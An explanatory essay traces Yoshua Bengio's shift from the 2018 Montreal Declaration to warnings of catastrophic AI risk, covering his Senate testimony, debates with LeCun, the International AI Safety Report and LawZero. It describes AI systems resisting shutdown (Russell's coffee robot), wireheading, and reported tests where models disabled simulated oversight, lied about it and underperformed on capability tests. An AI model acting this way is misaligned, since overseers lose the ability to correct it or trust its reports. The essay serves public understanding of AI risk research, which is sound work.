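# Yoshua Bengio's Path from the Montreal Declaration to Warnings of Catastrophic AI Risk

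## The Montreal Declaration and Bengio's views before 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI. He helped write the Montreal Declaration, a set of ten ethical principles for AI that the university published in December 2018. Since 2023 he has warned of catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, with human extinction as the extreme case. He thinks this could happen if people deliberately misuse an AI system, or if AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them, which researchers call loss of control. His earlier views are fairly well documented from 2016 on, which helps show how far they have changed.

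Bengio discovered neural networks as a master's student around 1985 and kept working on them through the late 1990s and early 2000s, when very few groups did. He explained the technique in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt Publishing, 2018). A deep network consists of many layers of simple computing units, loosely modelled on neurons. The first layer takes in the pixels of a photograph, the next ones respond to edges and corners, and the last ones to whole objects. The network learns these responses from millions of labelled examples, without anyone programming them by hand. After each guess, a procedure called backpropagation sends the error back through the layers and adjusts each one slightly, and the guesses gradually become good.

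Two other researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, sustained the field with him and later took posts at Google and Facebook. Bengio stayed in academia and founded Mila, Montreal's AI research institute. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019).

### How the declaration came about

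The Université de Montréal held a forum on the socially responsible development of AI on 2 and 3 November 2017. About 400 people came, and *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI* (Travers, 2017) reports that they discussed cybersecurity, legal liability, moral responsibility, cultural bias and the job market. The organisers closed the forum by releasing a draft declaration and inviting the public to help write the rest.

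The draft rested on seven values that a group of experts had proposed: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* recounts that more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders then took part in 15 workshops over three months. In groups of five to eight with a facilitator, they discussed imagined scenarios set in 2025 in schools, hospitals, courts, workplaces and "smart" cities. One group discussed AlterEgo, a classroom assistant that detects learning disabilities, and wondered whether a child would have to live with the resulting profile throughout his schooling. Another considered a refrigerator, watches and phones that pass a couple's eating and sleeping habits to their health insurer. A third discussed Vigilo, a robot that looks after an elderly woman with dementia while her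 family checks every interaction. That group proposed that research programmes support open-source algorithms to lower costs and increase transparency.

Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, later told Canada's Parliament that the process included more than 20 public events over eight months, mainly in Quebec but also in Paris and Brussels (testimony on openparliament.ca). He argued that experts could clarify the dilemmas but should not settle them alone in a diverse society, and that without participation the public would have little reason to trust the people building AI.

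The final text came out on 4 December 2018, before an audience of about 500 by Bengio's account in The Conversation. These are the ten principles of Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, in brief:

- Well-being: AI systems must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow.
- Autonomy: they must respect people's autonomy and increase their control over their own lives.
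- Privacy and intimacy: people need protection from intrusive AI systems and data collection.
- Solidarity: AI must be compatible with the bonds between people and between generations.
- Democratic participation: AI systems must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and subject to democratic scrutiny, debate and control.
- Equity: AI must contribute to a just and equitable society.
- Diversity and inclusion: AI must leave social and cultural diversity intact and must not narrow people's choice of how to live.
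- Prudence: everyone who develops AI must anticipate its harmful consequences as far as possible and take steps to avoid them.
- Responsibility: AI must not lessen the responsibility of human beings for decisions.
- Sustainable development: AI must be environmentally sustainable.

The order of the principles implies no ranking, Dilhac told Parliament, and the text is not binding. He compared it to the Helsinki Declaration in bioethics and hoped that industrial standards and laws would follow from it. The declaration has about 60 more specific clauses under its ten principles, along with 35 policy recommendations. The final list adds solidarity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development to the seven starting values, and no longer gives knowledge its own heading. Prudence, the principle closest to Bengio's later concerns, was therefore added after the first draft.

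The declaration does not contain the words "superintelligence", "singularity" or "strong AI", and no clause deals with AI systems that escape human control. Its preamble describes a "first danger" of AI as the illusion that people can master the future through calculation. The method probably explains part of these omissions, since workshops on topics such as a refrigerator in 2025 were unlikely to lead to a clause on superintelligence.

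Bengio was one of fourteen members of the scientific team on the declaration's drafting committee, which Dilhac led, and he also sat on the steering committee. Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, led the citizen deliberation; Bengio is not listed in that working group or in the group that wrote the recommendations. Accounts of the declaration's origin differ slightly but can both be true. According to the OECD's profile *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, Dilhac instigated the project in 2017. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a retrospective from 2023, Bengio recalls starting a discussion with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities about ethical and legal guardrails, which "led to" the declaration. Because he helped draft the text and promoted it in the press, it is fair to say he endorsed it, but less fair to attribute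 the wording of any particular clause to him.

### What he feared, 2016 to 2019

There are better sources for Bengio's own views, starting with *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), an interview published in MIT Technology Review in January 2016. Knight asked him about the idea that AI could start improving itself and then become difficult to control. Bengio replied that nobody builds AI that way. He said a machine learns from millions of examples through a "painstaking, slow process". It does improve itself, but very slowly and in very specialised ways, and the algorithms are nothing like self-programming viruses. He also said he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity".

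This is a good argument about the systems of 2016, but it doesn't cover later ones. Bengio named some of what the machines of the time lacked. They still needed humans to label their training data, and they did not understand language, which to him meant being able to read a paragraph and answer any question about it as reasonably as a human would. "We are still far from that," he told Knight. He agreed that people should already be discussing the consequences of AI. He worried about bad military uses, manipulation through very smart advertising, and job losses, and he wanted a collective response from society instead of "the law of the jungle".

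Ford recorded his interviews between February and August 2018, while the Montreal consultation was under way, and Bengio gave him much the same list at greater length. Bengio thought the worry about mass job loss was not overhyped, though it was unclear whether the losses would take one decade or three. He was open to a basic income and wanted pilot experiments. He had signed a letter to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be heading towards research on autonomous weapons. He argued that machines should not decide whom to kill or whether a prisoner goes free, because they have no moral understanding. Ford objected that human judgement is often poor, and that a security robot could take a bullet before shooting. Bengio still preferred an imperfect human judge to a machine "that doesn't understand what it's doing". He also considered the use of AI in advertising dangerous for democracy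 after the scandal over Facebook and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

Ford then brought up the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about an existential threat from superintelligent AI that keeps improving itself. "I'm not concerned about these things," Bengio answered. He said it was fine for some people to study the question, but such scenarios did not fit the way researchers build AI. He had no idea whether things would be different in a few decades, but for now it was "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He added that these fears perhaps distracted from problems that governments and companies could act on immediately, such as killer robots, political advertising and biased data. Ford gave every interviewee the edited transcript to revise and expand, so this was a considered answer.

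Bengio's essay for The Conversation, published the week the declaration was launched, has the same priorities but is more political. He objected to lethal autonomous weapons because machines do not understand the human and moral context, and because the weapons could destabilise the world order. He reported strong support among computer scientists for a guaranteed income as a response to AI's effects on jobs. He explained that a system trained on records of human behaviour learns the biases in them and can then reinforce them. For example, if police send more officers to a district that the software marks as risky, the officers report more crimes there, and the new figures confirm the software's estimate. He wanted governments to require companies to use methods that reduce bias. He was very hopeful about medicine, and thought AI was very likely to transform it completely within ten years.

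Near the start of that essay, he also wrote that others can exploit new knowledge "for beneficial or harmful purposes". This idea, known as dual use, does not fit easily with Bengio's recollection in 2023 that he had never thought to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous. Perhaps he had accepted the general point without applying it to his own research, which still looked harmless to him in 2018.

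The last of these texts is an interview Bengio gave to Nature in January 2019, published that April. In the passages quoted by Common Dreams, he was most troubled by what was happening out of public view in military labs, security organisations, and companies that serve governments or the police. He listed killer drones and surveillance first, then the use of AI by people in power "to keep that power, and to increase it", then racial and gender discrimination. "Self-regulation is not going to work," he said. The week the interview appeared, he joined more than two dozen researchers in calling on Amazon to stop selling its facial-recognition software to police departments.

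### What he already knew about catastrophic risk

From 2016 to 2019, the harm Bengio described nearly always came from people: generals, advertisers, employers, police forces and autocrats. But he had also heard the best advocates of the other argument, that AI itself could cause harm.

In January 2017 Bengio attended a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 guidelines from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The last five concern the long term. They call for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI in proportion to their expected impact, strict safety and control measures for systems that recursively improve or copy themselves, and superintelligence that benefits all humanity rather than one state or organisation. At least 90% of the participants supported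 each principle, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

Bengio signed the principles. He told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he disagreed with some of the wording but thought it important to send a message. He confirmed that he had not thought as much about AI safety before the conference, and said that the discussions, particularly a talk by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had left a strong impression. One principle states that designers should build highly autonomous systems whose goals "can be assured" to match human values. Bengio found "assured" too strong, because perfect alignment might be impossible. He also felt that the meeting had paid too little attention to unethical uses of AI, a problem that would grow with the power of the technology, and he thought misuse much more likely in a violent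 and unequal society. Conn's published questions cover none of the five long-term principles. Bengio's signature therefore shows that he knew the argument about existential risk and was willing to be associated with it, but it is weak evidence of how seriously he took it.

Ten months before the Montreal forum, a future member of the drafting team signed a document with principles on superintelligence and existential risk. The Montreal text contains no such principles. Ignorance of the argument cannot explain the omission, at least in his case.

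In July 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for technical research at Mila on potential risks from advanced AI, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017). Its staff reported "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and theirs, though some of their technical advisers had reservations about his research plan. Bengio's group therefore already had a grant to study the question when he told Ford in 2018 that it was fine for some people to do so.

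By 2019 Bengio could accurately explain the case for loss of control, and he did so in public. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an article against fears of an AI takeover, and Russell answered them on Facebook. The exchange is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a capable AI system a reason to protect itself and gain power, because both help it reach the goal. Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If there is any chance that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off that person, then the plan with the highest reward includes pressing the button. The robot needs no survival instinct to do this. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out the safeguards,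 that people could correct a bad objective once they noticed it, and that a second machine built to stop a rogue one would defeat it.

Bengio pressed LeCun to answer Russell and then summarised the dispute for both sides. He thought it was about whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. It seemed reasonable to expect that they would, though it was not clear that they could "for sure". He suggested that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of success, whereas Russell would not accept even the remaining existential risk. Bengio found it hard "to completely deny" that AI systems might one day, though "probably not in the near future", surpass human intellect in ways that defeat every attempt to give them safe objectives. This was far from dismissing the idea as "science fiction". He also liked Russell's proposed remedy, a machine that remains uncertain about what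 people want and so avoids actions that might hurt them. But he was still more worried that no one could guarantee that a single person would not unleash a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed, and he pointed out that such a system would not need to be superintelligent.

Russell published *Human Compatible*, his book on how to keep control of superhuman AI, in October 2019. Bengio read it before publication, and *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), a notice from Russell's research centre, CHAI, includes Bengio's advance praise. He described the book's subject as "machines that do what we ask but not what we really intend" and recommended it to anyone who cares about the future.

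It changed little in what he did. In retrospect, Bengio attributes this mainly to his belief that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". The systems in his lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He therefore expected society to gain large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also thought that an AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current methods, so there was little point in designing safety mechanisms for it yet. For the time being, he thought some adjustments would be enough, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

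Bengio's "decades to centuries" is a later recollection. In 2018 he declined to give Ford any date, "because we have no clue", and said only that human-level AI would not come in the next few years. He borrowed LeCun's image of climbers who reach the top of one hill and see more hills behind it, and said it was impossible to tell how many breakthroughs were still to come. The two statements are compatible, but the 2018 one is vaguer and gives less reason for calm than a confident estimate of decades would.

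From 2020 to 2022 he led the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. He also continued his research on making deep learning capable of deliberate reasoning, which he considered one of the main things it lacked compared with human intelligence.

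## 2023: why he changed his mind

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found that its answers to unusual questions were incoherent, so he thought it was a long way from deliberate reasoning. But he recalled in August 2023 that within a month or two he had grown more and more impressed. In 2016 he had told Knight that machines were far from understanding language. Now the best of them had mostly mastered it, which he had not expected.

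Bengio believed that deep learning had largely worked out what psychologists call "system 1", which is fast, intuitive thinking. He had argued in his papers that "system 2", which is slow, deliberate thinking, needed ingredients that neural networks still lacked. Yet ChatGPT usually appeared to reason, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was visibly better at it. Bengio thought it likely that OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental in the design and had simply used more computing power, longer training or better data.

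Bengio still thought AI systems lacked something they needed to reach human level. He was alarmed because he had spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might provide it. If his method or someone else's worked, human-level AI could be close. Outsiders can hardly check this reason, because it depends on how promising his unfinished research was, and researchers are not always the best judges of their own work.

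### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first public result of Bengio's change of mind was his signature on the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, and Bengio co-signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The signatories asked all AI labs to verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Other AI research could continue. The letter has since collected more than 31,000 signatures.

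Bengio's first reason for signing was the risk of misuse. Language models had absorbed much knowledge about people and society, and he thought bad actors could one day exploit it against democracy, public safety and national security. With a few instructions or a little extra training, someone could make a harmless model malicious at almost no cost. The program Auto-GPT had also shown how easily people could turn a chatbot into an AI agent that acts on the internet. Misuse had worried him since 2016, so his views had changed less than the signature suggested. By his account, he read more about AI safety only after this, and then concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which changed his work.

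By the end of May he had signed a starker warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", together with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by then, The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported. They included Hinton, Russell, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

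The sentence contains no probability, date, policy or account of how AI might kill everyone. The centre kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice the concern and to see how many others shared it. As a result, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign, and the heads of three companies could sign while continuing to build the systems in question. The statement is good evidence that leading researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, but not evidence of how likely extinction is.

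The next day the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In an August essay he wrote that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had actually said that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful. He explained that he had been changing his mind about whether the current direction of his research agreed with his values. The headline exaggerated, but he did express distress. In the same essay he called it "truly horrible" to entertain such thoughts and mentioned a 20-month-old grandchild.

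### The new forecast and the Senate

In that August essay, Bengio said with 90% confidence that he now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, instead of "decades to centuries".

Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published earlier that summer, in June, gave slightly different figures. It gave the same 5 to 20 years as a 95% confidence interval for superhuman intelligence, and his old range as 20 to 100 years. The difference between 90% and 95% hardly matters for a subjective estimate. The change in the old range matters more, from at most a century in June to "centuries" in August. These statements are therefore a more reliable record of his new forecast than of his old one.

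On 25 July he testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. His *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described three ways for AI to cause major harm. People may use it as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen. It may do unintended damage as a tool, as when a lending algorithm discriminates against people of colour, or when officers in a nuclear crisis trust a faulty recommendation. Or people may lose control of it, perhaps within a few years. Bengio had himself called this last case "science fiction" five years earlier. He now conceded that it might sound like science fiction, but insisted that it was "sound and real computer science".

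He then named four factors that governments could influence: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match human intentions, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. An AI that controls weapons can do more harm than one that controls a building's heating. The measures he requested were far stricter than anything he had proposed before:

- licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power;
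- independent audits, with criminal penalties for developing systems that have dangerous capabilities;
- strict rules or bans for methods that may give an AI goals of its own, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), until there is clear evidence that they are safe;
- a network of secure, non-profit laboratories in several countries to develop defences against rogue AI;
- a treaty, and a UN agency modelled on the one for atomic energy.

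In September he took his case to political scientists, in an essay for the Journal of Democracy.

### The argument for loss of control

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which Bengio published in May 2023, gives the fullest version of his reasoning as a series of hypotheses and claims, with objections and replies.

The argument starts with the brain, which biologists agree is a biological machine, so nothing in principle prevents people from building a machine with the same abilities. To reject this, one must suppose a supernatural ingredient or deny that intelligence consists of computations that could run on other hardware. Whether such a machine will come soon is a separate question, and that part of the argument depends on a forecast.

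A computer that learned as well as a human would surpass humans because it has advantages that brains lack, a point that comes largely from Hinton. Spoken language carries about 39 bits per second, whereas connected computers can exchange trillions of a model's parameters. Many copies of one AI system can each learn from different data and pool what they learn, and engineers already train large networks this way. Bengio told the Senate that a human would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read the text ChatGPT absorbed in a few months. These facts establish that computers have an advantage in speed and breadth. It is plausible, but not established, that this would give them better judgement.

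The claim that nobody knows how to control such an agent rests on a problem familiar to economists and lawyers. A contract cannot list every circumstance, so one party can follow its wording but defeat its purpose. Designing a goal for an AI system has the same problem, and a misaligned system would have no reason to respect the goal's purpose even if it understood it perfectly. Bengio gives the example of an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus to reduce the human population, because its instructions did not define harm clearly enough.

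He describes several routes from there to catastrophe. The simplest is deliberate misuse. Once a recipe for a dangerous autonomous AI is widely available, one or a few genocidal people would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and users had already found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release. A second route is through an AI's subgoals, which Russell and LeCun had debated in 2019. For example, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks may come to treat the enemy population as an obstacle. An AI may also learn to tamper with its own reward, which researchers call wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its brain electrically until it starves. Such an AI's main goal would be to keep the reward coming, which would give it reason to stop anyone from interfering.

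Competition makes each of these more likely. Armies and companies may find that an AI with more autonomy performs better, and people will copy whichever designs win. Over many small variations, this copying works like natural selection and favours autonomous systems, even if no developer wants a dangerous one.

Bengio claimed that a rogue AI *could* be built and *could* cause enormous harm, and he granted that neither claim shows it will happen. In August he used the example of two physicists to illustrate why this uncertainty still called for action. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take every precaution. Fermi was cautious as a scientist who avoids unsupported claims, and Szilard as someone who has to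 make a decision. Bengio wanted AI researchers to be cautious in Szilard's sense when they discuss policy.

The distinction is useful, but the example is persuasive partly because readers already know that the chain reaction worked. It also doesn't establish how much precaution a given probability justifies. A few months of extra safety testing and a global licensing system are both precautions, but they impose very different burdens.

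### LeCun, Mitchell and the Munk Debate

LeCun had seen the same systems and was not persuaded. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). On 22 June he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate.

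Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 64% still did afterwards. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this three-point shift as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The result is weak, partly because the voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the second vote by email, according to von Wendt's summary, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Von Wendt admits a heavy bias towards Bengio's side. Nobody knows how many people replied, and in any case a Toronto audience cannot settle whether the motion is true.

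In von Wendt's summary, Mitchell held that AI would remain below human level for a long time, that it has no will of its own, and that a truly superintelligent system would understand what people really want. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible, though important elements were missing. He denied that it would be dangerous, arguing that engineers would make it docile, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that good people would have better AI than bad people.

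A calculation from Bengio's June FAQ helps to locate the disagreement. He asked readers to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately order it to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even so, existing defences will protect us.

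The risk is then roughly A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If each probability were 50%, to take an illustrative figure, the risk would be about 19%. Mitchell's view amounts to a very low A, and with A at 1% the risk falls to about 0.4%. LeCun's confidence that engineers will make AI docile lowers C, but even with C at zero the risk is still 12.5%, because malicious people remain. For the risk to be very low, he also needs the defences to work almost every time.

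In July 2024, after many more debates with LeCun, Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, in which he challenged the assumption that good AIs would defend against bad ones. He argued that the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defence. An attacker can develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. He wrote that human armies rarely use such weapons because they might infect their own side, but this would not deter an AI.

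Bengio's reply on whether AI would be docile was much like Russell's in 2019, but he added that someone may simply give an AI the goal of preserving itself. He also argued that developers can forbid harm only in approximate language, and that when a task is hard to do within the rules, a capable system will look for interpretations that permit it, much as corporate lawyers do. Commercial self-interest would not reliably prevent this, he argued, since drug and fossil fuel companies have profited from products that harmed others.

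LeCun's best answer is still the one he gave Russell, that people can correct faults once they notice them. Bengio had told the Senate that people tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI there may be only a few chances. Here the two really do disagree about whether the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from. Neither had direct evidence, because no superhuman AI existed.

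Bengio replied to Mitchell that an AI may understand exactly what people want and still not do it. On timing, he pointed out that an AI need not match every human ability to accelerate a company's progress. If it equalled the best AI researchers, the company could run hundreds of thousands of copies. He agreed that the chatbots of 2024 reasoned and planned worse than people, but thought the missing step might be to combine GPT-4's knowledge with the planning of AlphaGo, the program that had mastered the board game Go. Of the objections, later progress has most weakened Mitchell's prediction that AI would stay subhuman for a long time.

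LeCun later gave an even shorter forecast than Bengio's. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects human-level AI in perhaps 5 to 10 years, though probably from designs other than language models. He argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and that they spend a fixed amount of computation on every answer. Models that work through a problem at length before answering have since weakened that last point. The two men no longer disagree much about the date, but LeCun still expects designers to build in guardrails, while Bengio still asks how anyone would know that they work.

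One objection is that this argument is Pascal's wager, in which an enormous loss justifies any sacrifice, however small its probability. Bengio replied that the probabilities are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He admitted that such numbers are subjective and cannot determine policy alone. Von Wendt had listed "10 to 50%" as Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe, but a comment under the summary, apparently by Bengio, corrected this to an estimate for superhuman AI, from a show of hands at a workshop.

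### Two accounts of the same change

In August 2023, Bengio said he had been calm earlier mainly because he believed human-level AI was far off. His forecast changed gradually over the preceding winter and spring as the evidence changed. He also said that he had been "somehow looking the other way", and that researchers find comfort in reassuring arguments because they want to think well of their work.

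By October 2026 this side remark had become the main explanation. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an appeal to company researchers, Bengio writes that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. When ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much". Here he describes a sudden change rather than months of gradual doubt, and he doesn't mention that he first responded by searching for failures. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he emphasizes his children's future, saying that he had known some of the safety arguments but did not take them seriously until he thought about it.

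Bengio gave all of these accounts after the event, and people are poor judges of their own motives. The 2026 version also suited his purpose, since he was asking readers to examine whether they were deceiving themselves in the same way. The earlier record partly supports both explanations. He changed his mind when new systems appeared, four years after he had accurately summarised the argument for loss of control, which suggests that the forecast mattered. But he told Ford in 2018 that nobody had a clue about the date, so he had little reason to treat the danger as remote, which supports the less flattering explanation.

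## 2023–2026: the international report, LawZero and calls to stop the race

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety. They agreed to support an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which Bengio has chaired since. In the same years he founded a laboratory, LawZero, and campaigned for his own views. The report's claims are much weaker than those in his speeches.

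### The International AI Safety Report

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024 with 75 contributors, in time for a second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. Bengio thought the field was moving too quickly for a yearly publication, so in October Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *First Key Update* (2025) covered the newest models. A second update followed in November. More than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February 2026.

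Bengio leads a writing team of just over 30 people. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD then comments on the whole text. So do senior advisers such as Hinton and Russell, civil society groups, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decide what to do with the comments. The British government, which runs the secretariat with Mila, agreed to leave the writers completely independent. China has had a member on the panel throughout. The United States had one in 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 edition does not name it among the panel's countries.

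The writers summarise research on general-purpose AI and recommend no policies. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, although a disclaimer warns that it does not necessarily represent his views. All editions divide the risks into three categories, but the contents of the categories have changed:

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Much the same |
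| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, global divide in AI research, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

The 2026 edition is narrower because the team chose to focus on risks from the most capable systems, where there is the least evidence. The team left broader questions to others, including a new UN scientific panel on AI.

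The 2025 edition describes broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some found it implausible, some found it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought its severity warranted attention. The report explains the disagreement by splitting the risk into two questions: whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control, and whether they would actually do so.

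The evidence on the second question included some small experiments. In one, researchers rewarded an AI for picking up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location. Mathematical results also support the point of Russell's coffee robot, that a capable system with the wrong goals would usually have a reason to escape oversight. But the report cautions that some of the main mathematical models falsely assume that an AI is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. They also rely on the idea of an AI's goals, which nobody can observe directly in today's systems. The results therefore do not show that such behaviour is likely in practice. Bengio's 2023 essays were less careful on this point.

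By February 2026 there was more evidence from leading models. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when given information that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also recognised more often that they were being tested, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. The 2026 edition adds a third question, about where people deploy AI systems and what they allow the systems to do. An AI with access to cloud computing has more opportunities to cause harm than a customer service chatbot.

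The international report still concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, because agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. This was a fair reading of the evidence through December 2025. But the same chapter notes that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so their trouble with long tasks was unlikely to stay reassuring.

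Ciarán Seoighe, the panel's Irish member, had his objections printed at the end of the interim report. He found its tone "excessively negative" and feared readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also considered it a significant omission that the report did not discuss conducting human rights assessments before building AI systems.

The team finished writing the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. In his own note at the front of the edition, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. ChatGPT had surprised him in much the same way two years earlier.

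Bengio usually keeps his roles as chair and researcher apart. When the 2026 edition came out, he spoke as a researcher in *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the news site Transformer. He said that an international agreement was in the "rational interest" of the countries involved, since each wants the others to follow rules, as with nuclear weapons. He also complained that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or keep politicians in power. The 2026 edition had dropped the previous edition's section on market concentration.

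Bengio also co-chairs the UN scientific panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. In the press release he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement concerns missing evidence of safety and is compatible with everything in the international report, but his personal demands go further.

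### LawZero and Scientist AI

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. He said he had founded it because leading models were showing deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero started with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy.

He thinks the trouble starts with how developers train these models. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he compared an AI that learns from experience to a baby tiger, which may grow into a friendly adult or a dangerous one. He said such systems have goals "that we did not put in".

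LawZero proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would look for explanations of what it observes, estimate how probable each one is, and use them to answer questions. It would not try to bring about any outcome. According to Fortune, Bengio wants it to have a "sense of humility" and give the probability that an answer is correct.

Scientist AI could use the same ability to act as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes to delete some old files, and Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance that this would seriously harm a patient. If the hospital accepts a risk of at most 0.01%, the guardrail blocks the action. These numbers are invented, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and the limit would have to be very low. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance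 of at least one harmful action that day is about 63%.

Bengio hopes that AI without goals can be more than a guardrail. In his April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he presented it as a possible first step towards safe agents.

One objection is that Scientist AI may not stay free of goals. Someone could turn a system that predicts the results of any action into an agent by adding a short program that queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries out that action. Bengio's approach avoids the kinds of training that he blames for unwanted goals, above all training by reward, which he had asked the Senate to restrict in 2023. That may well keep Scientist AI from developing goals by itself, but it can't stop other people from adding them, which is probably one reason he still wants regulation. Even though Bengio chairs the international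 report, its 2026 edition lists separating prediction from agency as only one of several research directions.

It may also come too late. In February 2026, Transformer asked Bengio whether researchers would solve the alignment problem before AI transforms society. "I really don't know," he said, adding that he was not confident enough to retire and leave the work to others. A month earlier he had said he was more optimistic because he had come to believe that building AI without hidden goals was technically possible. The two statements are consistent if he was confident that the method could work but unsure whether it would be ready in time.

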